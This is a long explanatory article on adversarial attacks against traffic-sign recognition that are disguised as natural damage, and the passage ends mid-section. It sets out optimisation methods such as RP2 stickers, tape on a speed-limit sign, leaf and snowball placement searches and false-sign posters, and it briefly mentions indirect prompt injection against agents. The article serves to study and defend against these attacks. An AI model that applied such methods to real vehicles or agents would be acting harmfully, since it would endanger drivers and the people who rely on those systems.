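# Attacks disguised as ordinary noise, and how deployed AI should act when it cannot tell

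## What counts as an attack disguised as noise

AI systems that drive cars or browse the web act on what they see and read, and much of it is damaged or wrong for innocent reasons. Signs fade or get covered by leaves, and web pages list old prices. Some attackers deliberately change a sign or a page and make the change look like ordinary wear or carelessness.

A stop sign has blotches over part of its lettering. Teenagers with a paintball gun may have made them, or sap from an overhanging tree could have left much the same marks. Or someone may have worked out which blotches make a self-driving car's software classify it as a different sign, and put them there. A car approaching the junction has to decide what to do from a camera image, within a few seconds.

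The Hawaii State Legislature's *Part IV. Traffic Signs, Signals and Markings* prohibits enforcing a rule that requires a sign against a human driver if the sign was out of position or not legible to "an ordinarily observant person". Courts there also presume that a sign placed roughly where the law requires one is official, unless someone proves otherwise. Neither provision addresses a sign that people read easily but a machine misreads.

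Road crews can mostly ignore what caused a sign's damage. ITE, the Institute of Transportation Engineers, advises evaluating any faded, defaced, leaning or missing sign "regardless of the root cause". For *Designing an Efficient Nighttime Sign Inspection Procedure to Ensure Motorist Safety*, Rasdorf, Hummer and colleagues (2006) rode along with North Carolina's inspection crews and put the damage rate at 2.37% of inspected signs a year. People damaged 1.3% of signs, natural causes 0.9%, and a combination of the two 0.17%. The most common causes were paintballs, gunshots, eggs and tree sap. Immaneni, Rasdorf and colleagues, in *Field Investigation of Highway Sign Damage Rates and Inspector Accuracy*, which draws on the same fieldwork, put the state's total at about 970,000 signs, so the rate implies that some 23,000 signs a year are damaged badly enough to need replacing. The fieldwork took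 place in 2005, when hardly anyone had a reason to attack a sign-reading computer.

### The terms

*Natural corruption* is a change to an input that arises without any intent to fool the system processing it. Rain, dirt, fading and honest mistakes on a web page all count. The paintball splat also counts, because the person who fired it wasn't trying to fool the system.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) stress that an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, whatever it looks like. Suppose two stop signs carry identical blotches, one set from a paintball gun and the other from an attacker. Only the attacker's sign would be an adversarial example, but no analysis of the camera image alone could tell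 the two apart.

A *disguised attack* is a change that an attacker designs to pass for natural corruption. The change is usually visible. Much of the early research on adversarial examples instead studied pixel changes too slight for a person to see. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need that degree of invisibility and found no compelling case. A disguised attack belongs to their looser category of "non-suspicious input", in which the attacker may produce any input that a human would take for a real one.

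An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions, such as clicking, buying or running commands, rather than only answering. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent operates a computer in a loop. The agent takes in a screenshot, picks an action such as clicking or typing, gets a new screen, and repeats until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps. For such an agent, a pop-up window or a dropped connection is natural corruption. A disguised attack may be a false statement that reads like an honest error, or stray-looking text written so that the agent treats it as an instruction (*indirect prompt injection*).

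A *fallback* is what a system does when it has low confidence in its reading of the situation, such as slowing down, checking again, asking a person or stopping. Self-driving cars need fallbacks even when nobody attacks them. Gilmer and colleagues point out that stop signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack the sign they should have, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. A car that can handle these cases already has some protection against an attacker. But a fallback starts only when confidence is low, so an attacker can try to avoid triggering it by looking for a change that produces a wrong reading with high confidence.

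### What the disguise does for the attacker

The disguise helps at two different moments, and an attack can have one benefit without the other.

While the attack is under way, the disguise keeps anyone from reacting. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, shaped their stop-sign stickers like graffiti, which people expect and ignore, so that the stickers would "hide in the human psyche". Similarly, if engineers have trained a driving system to carry on through dirt and leaves, the system has learned to overlook attacks that resemble them, and no fallback starts. Gilmer and colleagues add that an attacker may be able to use a less noticeable attack for longer before anyone detects it.

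If someone later finds the change, the disguise protects the attacker from blame by providing *plausible deniability*, which means that an innocent explanation remains credible. Stickers provide little of it, because anyone who peels one off can see that a person made it. Etim (2024) chose tree leaves for that reason in *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*.

A case that didn't involve AI gives some idea of how hard it is to show intent after the fact. Shortly before midnight on February 7, 1996, three 18-year-olds drove through a junction in Hillsborough County, Florida, where the stop sign was lying by the roadside, and a truck hit and killed them. Three other young people admitted to stealing about 20 road signs in the area but denied touching this one. The Los Angeles Times' *For Fallen Stop Sign, Vandals Face Life* (1997) describes a circumstantial trial, with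 no fingerprints on the sign and no eyewitness. The prosecution presented expert evidence that someone had pulled the sign out of the ground, while an engineer for the defence said a sideways force had struck it. At least 11 people testified that they had noticed the sign down in the day before the crash, but none had reported it.

The jury convicted all three defendants of manslaughter. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, one driver had testified to seeing a truck back up towards the sign the day before the crash. At later hearings, a key prosecution witness took back his account of when the thefts happened, and several people said the sign had been down for days. An appeal court reversed the manslaughter convictions in 2001 because the prosecution had made improper comments in its closing argument, and prosecutors then dropped the charges. The courts never reached a final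 answer on what brought the sign down, even though the suspects had confessed to nearly identical acts nearby, and someone investigating a wet leaf on a sign would start with much less evidence.

Fallen signs also supply the best objection to worrying about disguised attacks at all. Knocking a stop sign over, as Gilmer and colleagues observe, takes no knowledge of machine learning, works from every angle and in any light, and already happens. If the aim is a crash at one particular junction, they are right, and clever stickers are a waste of effort. But a fallen sign endangers every driver who comes along, and anybody can see that it is down. An altered sign that only software misreads singles out automated vehicles, while human drivers pass it with nothing to report. (The 11 silent witnesses suggest that drivers don't report much anyway.)

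### Random damage and chosen damage

For a mathematical reason, testing a system on a lot of dirt, fog and leaves does not make it safe from attacks that imitate them.

The classic test of this kind is ImageNet-C. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) corrupted a standard set of photographs in 15 ways, including snow, frost and motion blur, each at five levels of severity. A model's score combines its errors across all 75 variants.

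Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an image, $y$ for the right answer, and $c(x)$ for the image after a corruption $c$ from the set $C$ of corruptions that occur in the world. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right],$$

which is the classifier's accuracy averaged over corruptions, with each one weighted by how often it turns up. They contrast this with adversarial robustness, the accuracy that remains under the worst small change anyone could tailor to that classifier. A disguised attack combines features of both. The attacker has to stay inside $C$, or the disguise fails, but nothing obliges the attacker to draw from $C$ at random. What matters then is

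$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{c\in C}\mathbf{1}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right],$$

the share of images that the classifier gets right under every corruption in the set.

The gap between the two quantities can be very large. Suppose a leaf landing at random makes the classifier misread a certain sign 1% of the time, so that it scores 99% on the average measure. An attacker who tries 300 independent placements on a computer has a chance of $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95%, of finding at least one that works, and puts only that one on the real sign. The 95% is only illustrative, because real placements are not independent and a leaf that works on a screen may fail on the street. But the search takes little computation, and the defender never sees the failed attempts. The same procedure works for shadows, or for the wording of a paragraph on a web page.

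Sun and colleagues' results with computer-operating agents show that some ordinary disturbances do much more harm than the average, although their set-up had no attacker. They applied nine everyday disturbances to a standard set of desktop tasks. The best existing agent they tested finished 24.2% of the tasks on an undisturbed machine and an average of 18.1% across the nine disturbances (the paper's own average, 18.7%, includes the undisturbed runs). It finished 22.8% with stray subtitles on the screen but only 10.3% with pop-ups, so someone who wanted the agent to fail would choose pop-ups over subtitles. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old by now, so the differences between disturbances are more interesting than the absolute scores, which are a poor guide to current agents.

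Work on ordinary corruption helps a little against attackers. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that training on random noise moderately improves adversarial robustness, and that training against attacks improves resistance to many ordinary corruptions. The paper also argues that models will not be robust in the worst case until they are perfectly robust on average. For a fixed set $C$, this follows because a minimum cannot exceed an average. But networks can withstand random noise and remain vulnerable to attack, according to a proof cited in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019). Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that a defence attackers had already bypassed still substantially improved robustness to common disturbances.

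According to Gilmer and colleagues, whether collecting attacks and training on them is enough depends on who moves first. If the attacker's method takes no account of the defender's model, it produces a fixed range of inputs, which the defender can sample and learn. But an attacker who searches for inputs that fool the model itself can search again each time the defender retrains, so the samples from the last round become outdated.

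### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a car also has a detector that raises an alarm when a sign looks tampered with. How far to trust the alarm depends on the *base rate*, which is how common attacks are among the odd-looking inputs the system receives.

The following numbers are invented. Let 1 odd-looking sign in 10,000 be an attack, and let the detector catch 95% of attacks while giving a false alarm on 1% of innocent signs. Among a million odd signs there are 100 attacks, and the detector catches 95 of them. There are also 999,900 innocent signs, and they set off 9,999 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is right is

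$$\frac{95}{95+9{,}999}\approx 0.9\%.$$

Applied to North Carolina's 23,000 damaged signs a year, the same assumptions give two or three attacks and about 230 false alarms. Catching every attack would barely help, since only 1.0% of alarms would be real attacks. Cutting false alarms a hundredfold, to 1 innocent sign in 10,000, would raise that share to just under half. But a disguise makes false alarms hard to reduce, because the attacker has picked a change that resembles innocent damage.

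The low base rate also makes it hard for investigators to tell whether a misreading was caused by an attack. We can keep the invented base rate of 1 in 10,000 and assume that an attacker's leaf always causes a misreading, while a random leaf causes one 1 time in 1,000. If a car misreads a sign with a leaf on it, the chance that somebody placed the leaf is then about 1 in 11. That is far above the base rate, but much too low to justify accusing anyone.

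An alarm that is right one time in a hundred may well still justify slowing down and looking again, but it is a much weaker reason to stop suddenly on a fast road. The right response depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Base rates can also change. If an attacker finds a trick that works and repeats it on many signs in a week, a rate measured in a quiet year will badly understate the danger.

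An AI that cannot tell an attack from noise can make two kinds of mistake. *Overcaution* is using a fallback when carrying on would have been safe, and *undercaution* is carrying on when a fallback was needed. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has had trouble with both in 2026. A man in Denver has repeatedly pinned its cars in place with traffic cones, according to Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026). *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports a recall after several incidents in which cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. Software agents also err, even when there is no attacker. Sun and colleagues watched one keep trying to work on a computer with no network connection because it assumed the machine was in a normal state.

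## Graffiti-like stickers on stop signs, in the laboratory and on commercial cars

The best-known disguised attack on road signs uses a few printed, graffiti-like stickers. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, by Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues at four American universities, first described the stickers in the summer of 2017 and reported that they made an image classifier read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) reported the attack's 100% success rate, but cautioned that the software in real cars was probably more robust, since the researchers had trained their classifier on only about 4,500 signs. Later tests on production cars mostly support that guess for stickers that hide a sign, but posters that make a car detect a nonexistent sign have worked much better.

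### How Robust Physical Perturbations works

The researchers named their method Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It extends a standard way of attacking a single digital image. Given a photograph $x$, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the classifier output a label $y^*$ of the attacker's choice, by minimising

$$\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_p+J\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y^*\big).$$

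Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier with its trained parameters $\theta$. The loss $J$ measures how far the classifier's output is from $y^*$, the norm $\lVert\delta\rVert_p$ measures the size of the change, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily size counts. An attacker who knows $\theta$ can compute a good $\delta$ by making many small adjustments.

A change that works on one photograph will usually fail on a street. The car's camera records the sign from changing distances and angles, and the attacker can't alter the background. Printers get colours slightly wrong. A change too faint for people to notice may also be too faint for the camera to record.

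To deal with distance and angle, RP2 minimises the average loss over many pictures of the same sign. Some are photographs taken from different positions and in different light, and others are copies that the researchers digitally cropped, brightened or distorted. A single set of stickers has to work on all of them, so the algorithm moves and tilts the stickers to match the sign in each picture.

The researchers handled the background problem with a *mask*, a grid the size of the image with ones where a sticker may go and zeros everywhere else. Because the mask's position mattered, they first let the algorithm alter the whole face of the sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels, to see where the changes gathered. They then drew sticker shapes over those weak areas and ran the search again.

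For the printer there is a *non-printability score*:

$$\mathrm{NPS}=\sum_{\hat p\in R(\delta)}\;\prod_{p'\in P}\lvert\hat p-p'\rvert.$$

$R(\delta)$ is the set of colours in the stickers and $P$ is the set of colours the printer can produce. For each sticker colour $\hat p$, the score multiplies its distances from all printable colours $p'$. If the printer can match $\hat p$ exactly, one distance is zero, so the product is zero. Colours far from anything printable add a lot to the score, so the search avoids them.

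Together these pieces make up the full objective:

$$\underset{\delta}{\arg\min}\;\;\lambda\lVert M_x\cdot\delta\rVert_p+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big).$$

$M_x$ is the mask, so $M_x\cdot\delta$ is the part of the change that falls inside the sticker shapes. $X^V$ is the collection of pictures of the sign, $x_i$ is one picture from it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. The function $T_i$ tilts, shifts and scales the stickers to match the sign in $x_i$.

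The formula doesn't require graffiti. The researchers chose it because a road sign is plain, with few places to hide anything, and the stickers had to be large enough for a camera to see at a distance. The change would therefore be visible, but the mask let them decide what it looked like. One set of stickers spelled out LOVE and HATE. Another was a group of black and white blocks that could pass for abstract art.

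### Results on two small classifiers

The first version of the paper described attacks on one classifier, LISA-CNN, and the final version by Eykholt and colleagues added a second, GTSRB-CNN. LISA-CNN was a small network that recognised 17 common American signs and classified 91% of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs with American stop signs swapped in, correctly classified 95.7% of its test images and 99.4% of the researchers' own 181 stop-sign photographs.

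For the stationary test, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the drive-by test, they fixed a smartphone to a car, started recording about 250 feet from the sign and drove past at up to 20 mph. They then ran the classifier on every tenth frame. The *attack success rate* here is the share of images to which the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label, counting only views in which it classified an unaltered sign correctly.

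| Altered stop sign | Classifier | Stationary photographs | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | no figure |
| Abstract-art stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract-art stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The graffiti stickers failed five times, always when the sign was viewed from within 10 feet, and in four of those cases the classifier correctly identified the stop sign. The method also worked on household objects. One sticker made a standard image classifier mistake a microwave for a phone in 90% of views.

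A fallback rule might have the system look again whenever the classifier's confidence is below 80%. This rule would have caught every misreading the stickers caused on LISA-CNN, since none scored above 79%. It would have missed most of the misreadings on GTSRB-CNN, even though that was the more accurate classifier, because 10 of the 12 scored 86% or more and several reached 99%.

### Classifiers and detectors

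A classifier receives a picture of a sign and names the sign. A car needs a *detector*, which searches a whole street scene, draws boxes around objects and labels each box. In the 2017 experiments, the researchers cropped each image to the sign by hand, so the classifier did not have to find it.

An early rebuttal to RP2, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), ran two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the RP2 team's photographs and videos. Both found the stickered stop signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues argued that tight cropping and resizing had removed most of the effect of distance and angle, which RP2 was claimed to withstand. The classifiers in the RP2 tests also worked on images of 32 by 32 pixels, while each YOLO prediction drew on at least 64 by 64. And because a detector rarely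 places its box exactly, the sticker pattern would keep shifting within the box.

Cropping mattered, though less than the rebuttal suggested. When Eykholt and colleagues replaced the careful crops with partly random ones, the abstract-art stickers produced the intended label in 70% of images on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. They still produced a wrong label of some kind in 90% of images on LISA-CNN and 100% on GTSRB-CNN.

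Within a year of the rebuttal, the group that designed the stickers had adapted the attack to detectors. Hiding a sign from a detector is harder than fooling a classifier. YOLO v2 splits an image into a 19-by-19 grid and proposes five boxes per cell, 1,805 in all, and the stop sign has to stay below the detection threshold in every box. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) therefore minimised the highest stop-sign probability in any box. They placed the sign at random positions and rotations during the search. They penalised abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels, because blocky patterns lost their effect at a distance.

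Two rectangular stickers hid the stop sign from YOLO v2 in 85% of video frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors (146 of 230). When the team ran videos of the stickered sign through Faster R-CNN, for which they had not tuned the stickers, the outdoor rate dropped to 18.9% (47 of 249 frames). In a preliminary experiment, they put several copies of another sticker on a cupboard and an office wall, and YOLO v2 reported stop signs that weren't there in 25% to 79% of frames.

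Neither paper tested a complete car. Both assumed that a car would rely on the result from the majority of the frames it processed, so an attack would only need to cause errors in most of them.

Researchers now use RP2 mainly as a benchmark for defences. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports an experiment with two printed bars covering about 19% of a real 35 mph sign. Four ordinary classifiers, each tested at four distances of up to 4.6 metres, identified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 tests. Versions trained with the paper's defence were correct in 12 of 16. But the bars were generated using fixed models and not adapted to the defence, so the second result probably overstates how well the defence works.

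Some newer attacks use light that people can't see instead of graffiti-like stickers. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, displayed patterns in near-infrared light and tested them on 12 machine-learning models from up to 20 metres away. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) gives success rates between 79.8% and 98% for a camera on a car driving past at up to 30 km/h. Much less evidence comes from the sign readers built into production cars.

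### A strip of tape on a speed-limit sign

*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes an early test of a production system by the security company McAfee. The team began by reproducing the published stop-sign attacks on a webcam classifier in the laboratory. The classifier handled partly covered signs and randomly placed stickers well, but it misread signs with stickers in computed positions.

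The team then tried a 35 mph sign on a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X. Both had Mobileye's camera system with the EyeQ3 chip, which Tesla called hardware pack 1. Four computed stickers made the car read 85 mph almost at once. The team kept removing stickers to find out when the attack would fail, but the car still read 85 when the only alteration was a piece of black electrical tape, about 2 inches long, that lengthened the middle bar of the 3. Many people who looked at the sign didn't realise anyone had altered it.

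On some of these cars, the cruise control could set its target speed from the sign reader. With the tape in place, the test car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it got there. The attack seemed to work only with the first release of the feature, and only if the driver double-tapped the control lever.

The production camera was easier to fool than the laboratory classifier, contrary to what IEEE Spectrum had expected. The final attack also needed no optimisation. Lengthening the middle of a 3 makes it look more like an 8 to a person as well, and someone who had never heard of adversarial examples could do it with tape as a joke. That helps an attacker, because the tape, though obviously man-made, doesn't suggest that whoever applied it was thinking about software.

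The weakness was in one generation of cameras. McAfee also tried a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest system and couldn't fool it, though McAfee described this testing as very limited. Mobileye said its newer versions handled such cases, but neither Mobileye nor Tesla announced plans to fix the older platform. According to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016. McAfee called the work "highly academic" for the time being.

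### Thirty tests on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they presented at a security conference in February 2025. They used four recent car models from popular brands, while the two earlier academic studies they knew of that had tried stickers or posters on a production car used one model each. To protect the manufacturers, they called the cars C1 to C4 and published only a list of five candidates, which includes the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry.

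These were *black-box attacks*, in which the attacker has no access to the target model's inner workings. Wang and colleagues computed stickers against two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, hoping the stickers would also work on the cars. They reproduced three attacks meant to hide a sign: RP2, SIB (Zhao and colleagues, 2019) and FTE (Jia and colleagues, 2022). They used a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign.

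Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, making five pairings of car and sign. Three attacks, each computed separately against two detectors, gave six versions to test on each pairing, or 30 combinations in total. The researchers tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph across the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when it should have. With clean signs, every car showed the right sign every time.

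| Car | Attacks that hid the stop sign | Attacks that hid the 25 mph sign | Remembers signs after they disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0 of 6 | car doesn't read it | no |
| C2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | yes |
| C3 | car doesn't read it | 0 of 6 | yes |
| C4 | car doesn't read it | 0 of 6 | yes |

Two of the 30 combinations worked (6.67%), whereas the original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% against unfamiliar models. The two that worked were RP2 stickers computed against Faster R-CNN and SIB stickers computed against YOLO v5, and each hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. For RP2, this was far more than the 18.9% of frames reported in the 2018 paper would suggest.

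The 6.67% and 51.6% figures are only roughly comparable, because earlier work generally counted video frames while Wang and colleagues counted drive-bys. Three runs per combination is also very few, since an attack that worked 60% of the time would fail all three runs about one time in 16. Wang and colleagues reply that each run gives the car several chances to see the sign, and that every combination gave the same result in all three runs. It still seems that most published stickers don't hide signs from most cars, but that a particular car can be highly vulnerable to a particular sticker.

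### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory was part of the explanation. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past the spot where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved in every run as if it were still there. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically keeps a lost object in memory for less than three seconds. These cars kept the sign in memory until they had driven past its location, however long that took. Wang and colleagues call this *spatial memorization*.

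It undermines the assumption that a car goes by the majority of frames. Suppose a car has $n$ separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack defeats each chance independently with probability $p$. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed every time, because a single detection puts the sign into memory:

$$P(\text{hide})=p^n.$$

To invent a sign, the attack has to succeed only once. It fails at every chance with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

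$$P(\text{invent})=1-(1-p)^n.$$

With ten chances, the two kinds of attack come out very differently:

| Success at each chance | Hides a real sign | Invents a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 65.1% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 34.9% | all but 1 in 10 billion |
| 99% | 90.4% | practically certain |

To have an even chance overall, a hiding attack must work 93.3% of the time at each chance, and an inventing attack only 6.7%.

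Real chances are not independent, because a sticker that fools the camera at 20 metres will probably fool it at 19 metres too. If all ten chances went the same way, both probabilities would equal $p$ and memory would make no difference. Actual cars should fall between these two cases, so the table shows the largest gap that memory is likely to create.

The metrics in the paper apply the same reasoning to road measurements. Let $d$ be the distance at which the car would detect a clean sign, $v$ its speed, and $t$ the time it needs to memorise a sign. The car covers $vt$ metres in that time, so it has $d/(vt)$ chances. The researchers divide the approach into $k$ stretches (the paper writes $n$) and measure the share of frames, $f_i$, in which the attack works in stretch $i$. Then

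$$\mathrm{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\left(f_i^{\text{hide}}\right)^{d/(kvt)},\qquad \mathrm{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}\left(1-f_i^{\text{appear}}\right)^{d/(kvt)}.$$

SysHA is the estimated success rate of a hiding attack, and SysAA is the estimated success rate of an appearing attack, the paper's term for an attack that makes the system detect a sign that isn't there. If every $f_i$ equals $p$, both reduce to the simple formulas above with $n=d/(vt)$.

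Against a detector whose parameters the attacker knew, the reproduced RP2 stickers hid the sign in nearly every frame between 20 and 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The simple average over six stretches was 56.8%. If a car takes half a second to memorise a sign, SysHA is 2.3% for a 30-metre approach at 30 mph. If it takes a full second, SysHA is 15%. All that is known about the cars' true memorising time is that one second is enough, so Wang and colleagues averaged SysHA over a range of times and speeds and got 6.6%. By the same method, SIB fell from a simple average of 87.1% to an average SysHA of 45.1%, and FTE fell from 47.5% to 5.2%.

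SIB also has a version that makes detectors report stop signs that aren't there. Counted by frames, the hiding version did about three times as well as this false-sign version against a known detector. When the metrics account for memory, the false-sign version does better, succeeding 87.6% of the time compared with 45.1% for the hiding version. On unfamiliar detectors, the false-sign version succeeds 64.2% of the time and the hiding version 12.4%.

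It is less clear how much memory explains the results on the four cars. C1 resisted all six attacks even though it showed no such memory, and C2, the only car that any attack fooled, did have it. Differences between the cars' detectors must explain much of the outcome.

The low test speed and the scoring rule may also make hiding attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the sign, compared with under 4 seconds at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to memorise a sign, an attack that blocks each attempt 90% of the time would hide the sign in about 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph. The test also counted an attack as a failure if the stop sign appeared on the dashboard at any time before the car passed it. A car travelling at 30 mph needs roughly 13 metres to stop even under hard braking, so it could not stop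 in time if it first detected the sign at 8 metres.

For a misreading like McAfee's, where the car sees a speed limit sign but reads the wrong number, the effect of memory depends on a design choice that Wang and colleagues did not test. The attack needs to work when the car is close if a later reading replaces an earlier one, but from far away if the first reading stands.

### False signs on production cars

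In a statement from UC Irvine (2025), Wang said that memory made faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". But the four-car test covered only hiding stop signs, so the evidence for this came from the metrics and research models.

Direct evidence came later that year from *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used an image generator to design posters that look like adverts or street art to people but that detectors classify as road signs. They drove cars from two leading brands past the posters, ten times per scenario, while a passenger watched the display. A false sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning of children crossing. The researchers cleared the cars' memory between runs so that earlier detections could not inflate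 the count.

This supports the prediction that false signs are the easier attack, although the method was also newer and stronger than those in the four-car test. The two studies probably used different cars too, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from memory.

Inventing a sign also suits an attacker who wants an innocent explanation, because nobody has to touch an official sign. The poster can hang on a billboard or the back of a van, and Ma and colleagues list "legal plausibility" among its advantages, since it looks like ordinary urban imagery that breaks no traffic rule. The disguise is far from perfect, though. Of the 121 people they surveyed, 21% thought the image was a real sign, and only 41% thought it was likely to appear in daily life.

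A car that shows a false stop sign on its dashboard will not necessarily brake. In a simulator, Ma and colleagues' false stop sign made the car stop in all ten trials, while three versions of older attacks, including SIB, never did. The detector recognised SIB's poster only from about 15 metres away, too late to affect the car's driving. A high SysAA score therefore does not guarantee that the car will react. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), which put the patterns on groups of pedestrians, also reports cases where the detection model frequently detected stop signs but the vehicle kept driving.

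Requiring more detections before the car memorises a sign would reduce false signs but make the car miss more real ones. Suppose it needs three detections in ten chances rather than one, again treating the chances as independent. A poster that the camera mistakes for a sign 10% of the time would then register as one in 7.0% of approaches, down from 65.1%. But stickers that hide a real sign 90% of the time would make the car miss it in 93.0% of approaches, up from 34.9%. Even without an attacker, the car would also miss a muddy stop sign in 93.0% of approaches if the camera could make it out only one time in ten.

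## Leaves, snow, shadows and worn paint on traffic signs

Leaves, snow, rust and shadows appear on signs naturally, unlike stickers and tape, and since 2022 several research groups have used them to fool image classifiers. The attacks usually work in computer tests, but there is little evidence from outdoor tests, and none of these studies tested a production car.

### A leaf in the right place

For their deniable attack, Etim and co-author Jakub Szefer pasted pictures of maple, oak and poplar leaves onto photographs of five American signs. They then ran LISA-CNN, the small classifier from the sticker experiments, on the edited photographs. It has only three convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns.

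They chose each leaf's position, size and rotation with a *grid search*, which tries every combination of a fixed set of values. The program lays a grid over the sign, puts the leaf at every grid point where the whole leaf fits, and records the classifier's output. It repeats this for leaf sizes from a tenth to half of the sign's area and for eight rotations 45 degrees apart. Of the placements that produce a wrong label, it keeps the one with the highest confidence. This is a black-box attack, but the attacker still needs a way to query the classifier many times and see its confidence scores.

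The search found a misreading for 10 of the 15 sign-leaf pairs. The percentages are the classifier's confidence in the wrong label.

| Sign | Maple | Oak | Poplar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | pedestrian crossing, 97.2% | pedestrian crossing, 97.1% | pedestrian crossing, 96.7% |
| Pedestrian crossing | signal ahead, 77.9% | signal ahead, 79.9% | signal ahead, 81.7% |
| Turn right | pedestrian crossing, 63.5% | signal ahead, 42.4% | added lane, 37.6% |
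| Stop | pedestrian crossing, 59.2% | correct | correct |
| Yield | correct | correct | correct |

These are the best placements from a long search on one photograph of each sign. No one photographed a real leaf on a real sign, where it would curl, dry out and eventually fall off. A leaf that covers half the sign might also confuse human drivers.

Etim and Szefer don't report how often a randomly placed leaf causes the same mistakes, and without that figure nobody can tell an attack from bad luck. Their search must have produced a fair estimate, the share of grid positions that gave a wrong label. In the first section's invented example, a leaf on a misread sign had about a 1 in 11 chance of being an attacker's, because random leaves rarely caused misreadings. If random leaves fooled the classifier half the time, the chance would be about 1 in 5,000. The attacker would be very safe from blame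 but would have achieved little, because ordinary leaves would cause the same errors every autumn.

### Snowballs and plain rectangles

The same two researchers repeated the experiment with snow in *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (Etim, 2025). They placed each of nine snowballs drawn by image generators on Street View photographs of the same five kinds of sign. LISA-CNN misclassified 43 of the 45 combinations, and both exceptions were yield signs. With six of the nine snowballs, the model classified the stop sign as a speed limit sign. This experiment was also entirely digital.

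A full search took 12 to 96 minutes per image. Searching only a quarter of the sign, around the best spot for the first snowball, cut the time for later snowballs by up to 91%.

The classifier misclassified the merge sign as a pedestrian crossing with every snowball, at 96% to 97% confidence. It had made the same mistake with every leaf, at almost the same confidence. When 12 different objects all cause the same error, the most likely explanation is a weakness in how this classifier recognises merge signs. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) supports this explanation with an experiment in which a single plain black or white rectangle fooled LISA-CNN on stop, yield and merge signs. The leaf's shape is therefore probably very important to the disguise but has little to do with the error.

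### Steering the damage on a worn sign

Leaves and snow cover part of a sign. A more elaborate attack in *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (Irshad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes the sign itself look old. The researchers collected 4,529 photographs of signs, about half of them damaged, and trained an image-generating network to turn clean signs into damaged ones and back. The network represents each pattern of damage as a list of numbers called a *style code*. Changing the numbers changes the cracks, fading, rust and dirt but leaves the sign underneath largely the same.

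The attack searches for a style code that makes the classifier fail:

$$\min_{s}\;p\big(y\mid G(x,s)\big).$$

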